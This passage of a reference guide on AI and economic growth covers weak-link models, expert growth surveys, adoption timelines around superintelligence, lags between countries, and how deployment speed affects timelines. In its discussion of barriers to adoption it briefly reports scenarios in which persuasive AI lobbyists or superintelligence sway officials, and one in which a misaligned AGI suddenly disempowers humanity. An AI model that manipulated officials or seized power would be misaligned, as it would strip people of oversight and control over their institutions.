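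output = 1 / (0.5/design + 0.5/construction)

If both equal 1, output is 1. If design becomes infinitely productive and construction does not change, output only rises to 2.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The example above has σ = 0.5. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

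(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, so weak links constrain growth less in GATE.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
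| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These figures leave out the gains from moving workers and machines to other tasks, because the formula keeps them where they are. Half of labour income pays for cognitive work. If the people who did that work moved to the remaining jobs and were equally productive there, the labour available for those jobs would double. With σ = 0.5, output would then rise by 100% instead of 50%.

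#### The simulations

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti estimated how automation has affected the American economy since 1950. In the January 2026 version of their paper, the share of tasks done by machines rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grows about 5 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. The simulation continues this pattern and lets automation speed up research, which leads to more automation.

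Growth does accelerate, but slowly. Output is only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. A simplified version of the model shows why. If the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, the time until output becomes infinite is

years = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

Here Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 1.4. At that value, with initial growth of 1.4% a year, the explosion takes 178 years. A one-time 25% increase in research productivity raises output to 22% above trend after 20 years instead of 4%.

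The weakest part of the calibration is the history of automation, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each period. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' advantage shrinks to 1.2 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti warned that their numbers would change, and by March they had lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and added a second case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if past patterns continue. In the faster case, it reaches 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

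In slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raises the figures for the faster case to 7.3% and 13%. But this case starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, about twice the normal rate, so its dates are probably too early.

#### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, so the dispute is largely about when people stop being the weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things such as energy. Some jobs, such as caring for people with dementia, might still need a person, but the economy could expand without automating them. Bayesian Investor does not run the model with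 these assumptions, and the post's date for capable robots is much earlier than the one it attributes to Jones, which is the 2040s or later.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects to the structure of the model. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate process in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow quickly. The post acknowledges that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

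Binder's reply relies on people moving to the work that remains, as in Davidson's formula for research. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining task, which is harder for surgery than for cleaning. But it shows why a few human tasks need not stop an early boom.

These replies are stronger for growth after superintelligence than for growth over the next few years. Jones and Tonetti's main simulations extrapolate from a history in which machines took over tasks gradually. A superintelligence could do nearly all cognitive work and direct robots, so the number of tasks left to humans could fall much faster. Weak links would still matter where people insist on human service, where the law requires a person, or where there are too few robots.

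### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but think growth is extremely unlikely to exceed 10% in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, and point out that even 4.7% growth doubles income in 15 years. At 16.6%, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

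They argue that double-digit growth needs all of the following:

- **Fast automation across the whole economy.** Progress in software alone would not be enough, and slow adoption could delay the rest.
- **Continued high spending on what AI automates.** People might instead spend their money on human services, on goods that need scarce materials, or on anything else that machines cannot fully produce.
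- **Buyers and investment.** Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
- **No destructive cyber incidents.** AI-driven attacks could destroy economic value. As Jones notes, weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its harms arrive sooner, since damaging one link can be very costly.
- **Explosive technological progress.** AI would have to automate research and development.

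The spending assumption explains how factory output could grow rapidly without double-digit GDP growth. Suppose machine-made goods double in quantity every year while everything else stays the same. If these goods account for half of all spending, including investment, real GDP grows by about 41% a year. If their prices fall so far that they account for only a tenth, GDP grows by about 8%. Something similar has happened with computers. Phones contain far more computing power than any machine of the 1970s, but Jones's slides show information technology staying below about 4.5% of American output. Binder avoids this problem by measuring physical output and not converting it into GDP.

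The assumption about research is harder to defend as a requirement for fast growth, because the formula at the start of this section gives 45% growth without technological progress, and Binder's calculation also holds technology fixed. Both calculations do require very high investment. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would provide it, and that an automated economy could mostly produce machines for its own expansion. If so, weak consumer demand would not necessarily stop growth early on.

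The number of assumptions is also a poor guide to how likely double-digit growth is, because the assumptions are not independent. An AI able to automate all research would probably also make it easier to automate the rest of the economy and defend its computers. If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding, all five would hold 17% of the time under independence, but more often when some make others more likely.

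#### The bet

Moll has bet on a related claim. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho will pay MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen a total of $240,000 if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. Otherwise, Moll and Ho will receive $60,000. Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession would not count. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

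At these odds, someone who cared only about the expected payment would bet on fast growth if they gave it more than a 20% chance. That 20% is the break-even probability, not necessarily anyone's forecast. Moll would win even if growth stayed at 12% for years, which would contradict Moll and Imas's article, or if superintelligence arrived in 2035 and growth then exploded. The result will be better evidence about the speed of the whole transition than about growth after superintelligence.

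### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey. They forecast American growth first based on everything they expected to happen, then assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

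In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenario requires that these abilities cost no more than human work, but not that people use them widely. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Group | Growth expected in 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | Range for rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
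|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The growth figures are medians, and the range runs from the median 10th-percentile to the median 90th-percentile forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 if it grew at 3.5% a year, the economists' rapid-scenario rate, than at 2.5%.

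Economists who expected modest growth cited slow adoption, ageing populations, conflict, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. That record is a good reason for caution about growth while people still do most of the work, but it is weaker evidence about an economy in which they don't. The participants who expected the fastest growth mostly pointed to scientific breakthroughs.

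Karger and colleagues also tested whether people disagree about growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Better forecasts of AI abilities would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it could not correct for unmeasured differences between participants and non-participants. The 2050 forecasts also do not indicate how long superintelligence would have existed by then, if it existed at all.

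### Comparing the forecasts

Other published figures cover an even wider range. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu, cited by Jones and Tonetti, estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In one projection from *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection by the economist Tom Cunningham, generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Since they account for about 60% of the economy, output rises by 18% over ten years, and faster innovation adds another percentage point to annual growth. At the high end, Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Moll and Imas, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

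Anthropic has also published economic scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own and growth could reach 15% a year, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi.

| Source | AI that it assumes | Growth per year | Assumes superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | Automation continues its past pattern | 2.5% by 2075 | No |
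| Karger and colleagues, economists | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% in 2045–2049 | No, but may include it by 2050 |
| Moll and Imas | Rapidly improving AI over 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% | No |
| Jones, May 2026 | All machines improve as fast as computers | 13% by 2040 | No |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | AI does nearly all knowledge work by 2030 | 15% | No |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | AI can do 30% of tasks | Above 20% | No |
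| Bayesian Investor | Robots match typical workers by about 2030 | At least 30% by 2040 | Not stated |
| Binder | AGI with robots and 2017 technology | Physical output doubles about yearly | No |

None of these figures is a direct estimate of growth after superintelligence. The lower figures mostly describe economies in which people still do much of the work, so they probably underestimate it. Binder's figure is the most relevant because it assumes full automation, but it measures physical output and describes an automated economy that is already running.

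A forecaster could reasonably test annual growth rates of 5%, 20% to 30%, and 100%. The lowest rate assumes that regulation, scarce robots or demand for human services keep bottlenecks in place. The middle range allows for several years of building before output doubles. Growth of 100% is possible for a mature robot economy but much less likely during the first doubling, because the factories that make the robots would not yet exist.

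## Combining the estimates into the time available for adoption

Businesses can keep adopting earlier AI systems after someone builds a superintelligence, because superintelligence takes time to produce most of the economy's output. A forecaster can add that time to the interval between transformative AI and superintelligence, then estimate how far adoption will have progressed by the end of the combined period. The model below is an illustration built for this reference, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

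### The model

Divide the economy into the part that superintelligence drives and everything else. Suppose the superintelligence-driven part starts at a fraction f of the size of the rest and doubles every d years, while the rest stays the same size. After t years the ratio between them is f × 2^(t/d), which reaches 1 when t = d × log₂(1/f). If T is the interval between the first transformative AI and the first superintelligence, then

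time available = T + d × log₂(1/f)

If f is 1%, the superintelligence-driven part of world output has to double about 6.6 times to equal the rest. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so that part would start at roughly $1.1 trillion.

For adoption, suppose earlier systems reach half of their profitable uses eight years after the first transformative AI, and take ten years to go from 10% to 90%. On the logistic curve this is a k of 0.44, which is faster than the recent trend for work hours and slightly slower than the one for firms:

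s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.44 × (t − 8)))

With an interval of two years, the results are:

| Doubling time of superintelligence-driven output | Years after superintelligence | Total time available | Adoption of earlier systems by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3.7 years | 13% |
| 1 year | 6.6 | 8.6 years | 57% |
| 3 years | 19.9 | 21.9 years | Nearly 100% |

In all three cases, adoption is only 7% when superintelligence arrives, so most of the adoption in the second and third cases happens afterwards.

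The doubling time d applies only to the superintelligence-driven part of the economy, and the whole economy grows much more slowly at first. If that part doubles every year, the whole economy grows by 1% in the first year after superintelligence and by 33% in the last year before that part equals the rest of the economy. A forecaster with a growth estimate for the whole economy should not convert it into d. Total output has roughly doubled when the two parts are equal, so the forecaster can instead replace the second term of the formula with the time the whole economy takes to double after superintelligence arrives.

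#### Is a three-month doubling plausible?

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which explains his 2023 estimates in detail, suggests a way to check these cases. Davidson divides the time world output took to double by the time the next doubling took. In his table of past output, which starts in 5000 BC, this ratio never exceeds 2.7. For the transition to advanced AI, he expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, then ratios slightly below 2, and he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

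The most recent doubling of world output took 19 years. In the one-year case, the next two doublings take 6.7 and 1.6 years, which gives ratios of 2.8 and 4.2, close to what Davidson expects. In the three-month case, the next doubling takes 1.7 years, a ratio of 11. That acceleration would be about four times as sharp as any in his table, though still within the range he considers plausible.

### Changing the other inputs

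The next table keeps f at 1% and the adoption curve as before, and varies the interval.

| Interval T | Adoption if d is 3 months | Adoption if d is 1 year | Adoption if d is 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 9% | 46% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 13% | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 years | 36% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 years | 83% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Adding a year to the interval (T) adds one year to the time available, but adding a year to the doubling time of output (d) adds 6.6 years. The length of the interval therefore matters most if growth after superintelligence is very fast. If output takes three years to double, even an interval of six months leaves enough time for almost complete adoption.

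Because the interval is so uncertain, a single best guess can mislead. Eli Lifland's forecast for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence can be approximated as a 30% chance of six months, 30% of two years, 20% of five years and 20% of fifteen. Average adoption is 33% in the three-month case and 66% in the one-year case, compared with 13% and 57% if we use only the two-year interval. The average is higher because there is some chance of a long interval, in which adoption is nearly complete. Most individual outcomes are far from the average. In the three-month case, there is a 60% chance that adoption ends up at 13% or less and a 20% chance that it ends up at 98%.

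The starting share f has a smaller effect because it enters through a logarithm. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% adds 3.3 doublings. With a two-year interval and yearly doubling, adoption is 85% for a starting share of 0.1%, 57% for 1%, and 24% for 10%. A high starting share is possible if customers can switch from an earlier system to a superintelligence as easily as they now switch between models. A low one is more likely if the first superintelligence runs on a few computers and controls no factories.

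Holding the rest of the economy constant makes the time available too short. If the rest grows, superintelligence has to catch up with a moving target, and the doubling time of the ratio between them becomes

1 / (1/d − 1/r)

where r is the doubling time of the rest. If the rest grows at 3% a year, the time available rises from 8.6 to 8.9 years in the one-year case and from 21.9 to 24.9 in the three-year case. If earlier AI systems raise that growth to 10%, the three-year case becomes 36 years. The model also leaves out changes in what customers want. Firms that expect a superintelligence soon might wait for it and stop buying earlier systems, or they might keep cheap older systems for routine work long after superintelligence is dominant.

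#### A published pair of forecasts

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the length of two periods that both start with AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The "diffusion gap" lasts until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten. The "superhuman gap" lasts until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives it a 25% chance of being under one year, 50% of being under four and 75% of being under ten.

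Alexander concludes that superhuman AI usually arrives before AI of human ability has finished spreading. The full ranges support this, though the medians alone do not establish it. If the two gaps are independent and roughly lognormal, there is about a 65% chance that superhuman AI comes before AI does half of knowledge work.

The answer changes with a stronger definition of superintelligence. Alexander also considers an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. The median time from AGI to that is ten years, the same as for diffusion, so each is about equally likely to come first. In Alexander's most likely single scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, around when this stronger superintelligence appears and spreads "very quickly" out of the laboratories.

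### The hidden assumption

The three-month case combines two very different speeds. Earlier systems take ten years to go from 10% to 90% of their profitable uses. Superintelligence goes from 10% to 90% of total output in 19 months, which is more than six times as fast. Its share of output also follows a logistic curve in this model, with k = ln 2 / d, so the two speeds are directly comparable:

| Doubling time d | Years for superintelligence to go from 10% to 90% of output | Years for earlier systems to go from 10% to 90% of their uses |
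|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 10 |
| 1 year | 6.3 | 10 |
| 3 years | 19 | 10 |

Output cannot grow that fast unless people, or the AI itself, put something new into use quickly. Someone has to connect power, open factories, obtain permits and buy or use what the factories make. A forecaster who expects all this within two years of superintelligence needs to explain why similar work took a decade for the systems that came just before it.

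Suppose instead that the barriers had always been low and earlier systems spread four times as fast. They would then reach half of their uses after two years and go from 10% to 90% in two and a half years. In the three-month case, adoption after 3.7 years would be 95% instead of 13%. If earlier systems spread only twice as fast, adoption would be 43%.

In an intermediate case, superintelligence might lower the barriers to adoption for every AI system, for instance by writing the software that connects any model to a hospital's records. Adoption of earlier systems reaches 57% if it speeds up fourfold only when superintelligence arrives.

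| When barriers to earlier systems fall | Adoption in the three-month case |
|---|---|
| Never | 13% |
| When superintelligence arrives | 57% |
| From the start | 95% |

These results use the same interval and the same growth after superintelligence. They differ only in which systems benefit from lower barriers, and when.

Someone who accepts the 13% result could still reply that output can grow quickly without wide adoption. Instead of entering existing organisations, a superintelligence could direct new, fully automated companies in a few places with permissive laws, and these could outgrow the rest of the economy while hospitals and courts changed little. This forecast is coherent, but start-ups using earlier systems could also avoid many of the habits of older firms, so the forecaster still has to explain why they would not grow quickly too. One possible reason is that earlier systems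 cannot run a factory without people.

### Do the same barriers apply to all AI?

#### The case that they do

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that diffusion barriers "won't be overcome through capability improvement". Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. Reforming institutions can also take unpredictably long, because many parties have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that competition can absorb productivity gains. For example, if lawyers on both sides of a case become more productive, they may produce more documents without resolving the case any sooner.

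Summarising this side of the debate, Sarma and colleagues list regulatory approval, liability, managing change within organisations and the need for infrastructure as reasons for delay "regardless of capability level". They add that public opposition could slow adoption further, particularly where AI threatens jobs or raises safety concerns.

If this view is right, superintelligence also has to wait for permits, construction and institutional reform. Its output would then double at least as slowly as in the three-year case, and earlier systems would have decades to spread.

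#### The case that very capable AI gets past them

*The real AI deploys itself*, a post on the Substack newsletter *The Real AI*, accepts that friction will matter for AI "for the foreseeable future" but argues that it will not hold back what the post calls real AI, which would be at least as good as top human scientists. AI companies could use such a system as a team of scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists, and offer customers a month's free trial. Each copy of the system could share what it learned with all the others. Customers who disliked dealing with AI would face pressure to adopt it once their competitors did, and superhumanly persuasive AI lobbyists could fight regulation. The post concedes that mistrust and rules could persist, and expects friction to increase as AI becomes more important, but not enough to hold back real AI.

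AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. While hospitals were careful about official AI tools, many doctors began using ChatGPT on their own. In the project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Once AI companies have superintelligence, they could use it to influence officials to cut red tape. AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry has higher barriers, especially where firms need robots or refitted factories, but does not expect them to be insurmountable.

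In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects AGI to install itself, so a company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. Alexander thinks this consideration "dominates" once AI is superintelligent. Alexander also considers regulation a very strong argument for slower adoption, and attributes almost all of the chance that diffusion takes more than ten years to it. But regulation has delayed the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years, and success in lightly regulated jobs could help AI companies win approval elsewhere.

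#### Weighing the two

The arguments for fast diffusion mostly imply that barriers fall before superintelligence arrives. *The real AI deploys itself* notes that expert human labour can already remove much of the friction, but that such experts are scarce. AGI would end that shortage, because companies could run many copies of a system as good as a human consultant. Alexander's example of AI connecting itself to a company's systems also requires only AGI. If these arguments are correct, adoption should speed up during the interval, and the 13% result is too low.

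Either view, if applied consistently, usually gives earlier systems a large role. High barriers for all AI slow growth after superintelligence, which leaves time for nearly complete adoption. If barriers are low for all AI, 95% adoption is possible even in the three-month case. The low figure comes from assuming high barriers before superintelligence and low ones afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and this combination is an example unless the forecaster can justify the drop in barriers.

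There are a few ways to justify it:

- **Control of release.** If developers keep their best systems to themselves until they have superintelligence, the public will be adopting much weaker ones, which could not deploy themselves.
- **A threshold.** Overcoming some barriers may take abilities that only a superintelligence has, such as designing robots that need no scarce parts, or learning from a few experiments what now takes a long series of trials.
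- **Force.** The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation stops AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI suddenly disempowers humanity.
- **A very short interval.** If superintelligence arrives three months after transformative AI and its output doubles every month, the total time available is under ten months. Even with adoption four times as fast, earlier systems reach only 11% of their uses.

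Barriers can also differ across the economy, so a forecaster can apply different views to different parts of it. AI can write a training manual in minutes, but it may not be able to shorten a study that must follow patients for five years. Suppose more capable AI speeds up adoption fourfold in half of all uses and has no effect in the other half. Overall adoption in the three-month case would then be about 54%.

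Current data cannot settle the dispute because, as Sarma and colleagues note, fast uptake with small economic effects fits both a technology that spreads slowly and the early stage of one that will spread quickly. They think it may take experience with systems far more capable than today's to find out. Until then, a useful test is whether each new generation of models spreads faster than the last within the same regulated industry. If hospitals take just as long to adopt a much better system, that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If the delay shrinks each time, forecasters should expect it to keep shrinking before superintelligence arrives.

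### Lags between countries

The same reasoning applies to countries that adopt AI late. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's economic path L years later. If the leader grows at a rate g, the follower's income as a share of the leader's is

1 / (1 + g)^L

| Leader's growth per year | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| 18% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 30% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |

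If two countries grow at the same rate and one is 20 years behind the other, the follower has two thirds of the leader's income when growth is 2% a year, but about one 190th of it when growth is 30%.

This calculation has the same hidden assumption as the three-month case. A leader can grow at 30% a year only if its businesses put new technology to use very quickly, so the forecaster has to explain why the technology would still take 20 years to reach the follower. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the time the leader's economy takes to double, it falls from 20 years to 18 months, and the follower still has 67% of the leader's income.

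#### A model of catch-up growth

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, builds a fuller model of the problem. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The cost of using machines falls over time, and harder tasks become profitable to automate later. In a poorer country wages are lower and machines are harder to finance, power and maintain, so each task crosses that line later. The delay is

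lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is the poorer country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs, divided by the richer country's. If the disadvantage is tenfold and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), which the model accompanies, illustrates the effect of wages with a robot that costs $50,000 a year. Replacing a $65,000 worker in Seattle saves $15,000, but replacing a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, loses $48,000. Wage differences overstate the disadvantage of using robots in poorer countries, because workers there often also produce less per hour with the equipment they have. The relevant comparison is therefore the labour cost of each finished task.

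In Latham-Proença's central case, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, because the 16-point rise in growth compounds over ten years to a factor of e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95. The table above gives a similar figure, 19%, for a ten-year lag and 18% growth, but it compares a follower with a leader rather than the same countries with and without the delay.

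The evidence for these inputs is uneven. The ten-year lag draws on work by the economists Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years later than fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years later. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use a technology less once it arrives. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* explains in a footnote to its forum version that the 15-year transition is a compromise between about 5 years, if the whole economy moved as fast as software, and 30 years, if it followed the pattern of earlier technologies. The 18% growth rate comes from another published model of full automation, and the result depends heavily on it. If AI automates only half of the tasks people now do, growth peaks at 7.7%, and income without the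 delay is 1.8 times income with it, rather than 4.95 times.

#### Would the lag stay at ten years?

In Latham-Proença's equations, the lag and the speed of the transition both depend on how quickly machine costs fall, so he describes a fast takeoff with a long lag as "internally strained". If machine costs fell three times as fast, the transition in rich countries would shrink from 15 years to 5 and the lag from ten years to 3.3. Income would then be only 1.7 times as high without the delay as with it. If the lag stayed at ten years, the ratio would be 4.95 however short the transition was.

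He also warns that past lags come from technologies with ordinary payoffs. Enormous profits should speed up adoption if weak incentives are holding it back, but may do little where a country lacks electricity, skills or foreign currency, or where manufacturers sell scarce machines to high-wage countries first. The model leaves out fixed costs of adoption, such as building a reliable power grid before the first robot is worth buying, and these could keep the lag long even when machines are cheap.

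Coefficient Giving considers whether AI itself could shorten the lag. For example, a chemical plant in Nigeria that cannot find enough engineers might use an AI model instead. Coefficient Giving sees this as a reason for hope, but doubts that it outweighs the cost of machines, low wages, missing infrastructure and the larger share of physical work in poor economies. That doubt is reasonable for robots and factories, but less so for office work, where the main cost is computing and the AI can do much of the installation.

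Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the article, raised the opposite objection, that a fixed delay may be too optimistic because many countries never fully adopted electricity or computers. Countries that caught up in the past usually began with low-wage manufacturing, and AI could close off that route by automating the work. Coefficient Giving accepts that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country eventually gets the same boost.

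The size of the gap between rich and poorer countries after the first 25 years is also uncertain. The gap stays the same if growth remains high everywhere, and keeps widening if growth in rich countries continues to accelerate. It closes if the AI boost fades, because the boost ends later in poorer countries. Poorer countries could also catch up while growth stays high, but Coefficient Giving thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from machines, which have owners and cost money.

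### Common errors

- **Mixing capability dates with impact dates.** T runs from one level of ability to another. If a forecaster instead ends it when superintelligence dominates the economy and then adds the second term of the formula, the delay after superintelligence counts twice. In the one-year case this raises the time available from 8.6 to 15.3 years and adoption from 57% to 96%. Starting from an impact date causes the opposite problem. If transformative AI "arrives" only when earlier systems have reached half of their uses, in year 8, then superintelligence comes six years before it.
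- **Stopping the clock at superintelligence.** With a two-year interval this gives 7% adoption, whether superintelligence then takes 20 months or 20 years to dominate the economy.
- **Pairing slow early adoption with instant later adoption.** The forecast needs a reason why barriers that held back one system do not hold back the next. "It is smarter" is not enough, because the earlier systems were also getting smarter.
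- **Treating growth rates as levels.** Something that doubles every year from 1% of the economy is still only 2% of it a year later. A very high growth rate does not mean that superintelligence already produces most output. In the same way, a country can fall far behind in relative terms and still become much richer. In Latham-Proença's central case, average income in the delayed countries rises about fivefold in 25 years, from $4,200 to roughly $22,000. Without the delay it would be about $108,000.
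- **Choosing each input separately.** Fast growth, short lags and quick adoption tend to occur together because they partly have the same causes. A forecaster who draws them independently will produce many combinations that are hard to explain, including the one behind the 13% result.

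## Working out whether faster deployment lengthens or shortens the period

People who argue about faster deployment may mean that a company releases a model it already has, persuades more people to use a model it has released, or builds a stronger model sooner. Each affects the length of the period between transformative AI and superintelligence differently.

The period starts once a transformative system exists, even if nobody outside the company can use it. Releasing that system, or helping hospitals adopt it, can therefore change only the date of superintelligence. Building stronger models sooner also makes the period start earlier, so it lengthens the period only if it brings transformative AI forward by more than it brings superintelligence forward. Releasing weaker models before the period begins can also move both dates, mainly by attracting money.

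### The causal paths

| Path | Main cause | Transformative AI arrives | Effect on the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers use up spare chips, money or known methods | Building stronger models | Sooner | Longer, unless the spare resources grow back |
| Customers' payments fund more investment | Heavy paid use | Sooner | Shorter, unless spending has already reached its limits |
| Researchers get better tools | Release inside AI companies | Sooner | Shorter |
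| Models learn from real work | Use across many industries | Possibly sooner | Shorter, if superintelligence needs the experience |
| Customers take computing power from research | Heavy use | Slightly later | Slightly longer |
| Governments react to harms or job losses | Visible effects of use | Depends on when they act | Longer, if they restrict research |

Investment has the clearest numbers. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's framework, estimates that effective compute in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year over the previous decade. Higher spending contributed half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. For the period in which AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to all of them, the slides project that spending will double each year, chips will improve 1.6-fold and algorithms 6.3-fold, so effective compute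 will grow about 20-fold a year. At that rate, crossing a 3,000-fold gap in effective compute would take 2.7 years, or 3.5 years if spending stopped growing.

All the growth in spending therefore shortens this period by about ten months, and customers' payments fund only part of that growth. Revenue could have a larger effect in full, because companies also spend it on research into chips and algorithms.

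Early spending could even lengthen the interval. *AI Timelines*, a discussion between forecasters including Cotra and Kokotajlo, notes that developers can scale up quickly while they are buying chips that already exist, but must later wait for the semiconductor industry to expand. If they have to start waiting before transformative AI arrives, progress during the interval will be slower. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would come first.

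Better research tools shorten the period, but they depend little on public release. *AI Timelines* notes that much of the difficulty of shipping a product comes from making it useful to ordinary consumers, so companies can use new abilities internally sooner. How much the tools help is uncertain. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* argues that systems able to complete eight-hour engineering tasks are unlikely to speed up AI research enough to bring later milestones much closer. METR's more recent range for Anthropic, a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, neither confirms nor rules this out.

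Serving customers takes up chips that researchers could use. If a company raises the share of its computing power that serves customers from 25% to 50%, research loses a third of its computing power. If research computing power otherwise grows 3.75-fold a year, as the figures from Genewein and colleagues imply, this causes a one-time delay of less than four months. Customers mostly compete with experiments for chips, since final training runs use only about 10% of research computing power, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by felipecalerof. Customers' payments can also buy replacement chips, so this path probably has the smallest effect of the six.

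Regulation could have a much larger effect, depending on politics and on what governments restrict. felipecalerof proposes taxing the use of highly capable models to slow job losses, and limiting research computing to slow the rise in abilities. The limits would lengthen the period directly, so rapid adoption could lengthen it if governments became alarmed enough to restrict research. A tax alone would mainly slow adoption, and research inside AI companies could continue at nearly the same speed.

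### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused resources or abilities that allows a sudden jump once someone uses it. For example, if chips become much cheaper while developers hold back, the first company to resume can train a far larger model in a single step.

The best-known case for moving early is *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It argues, in part, that OpenAI should release successively stronger systems so that people and institutions can adjust while the stakes are fairly low. Releasing systems this way would make the effects of AI more gradual even if its abilities rose just as fast.

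In a separate passage of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is then slow or fast. He writes that many at OpenAI consider an early AGI and a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thinks an early AGI makes coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less of a compute overhang.

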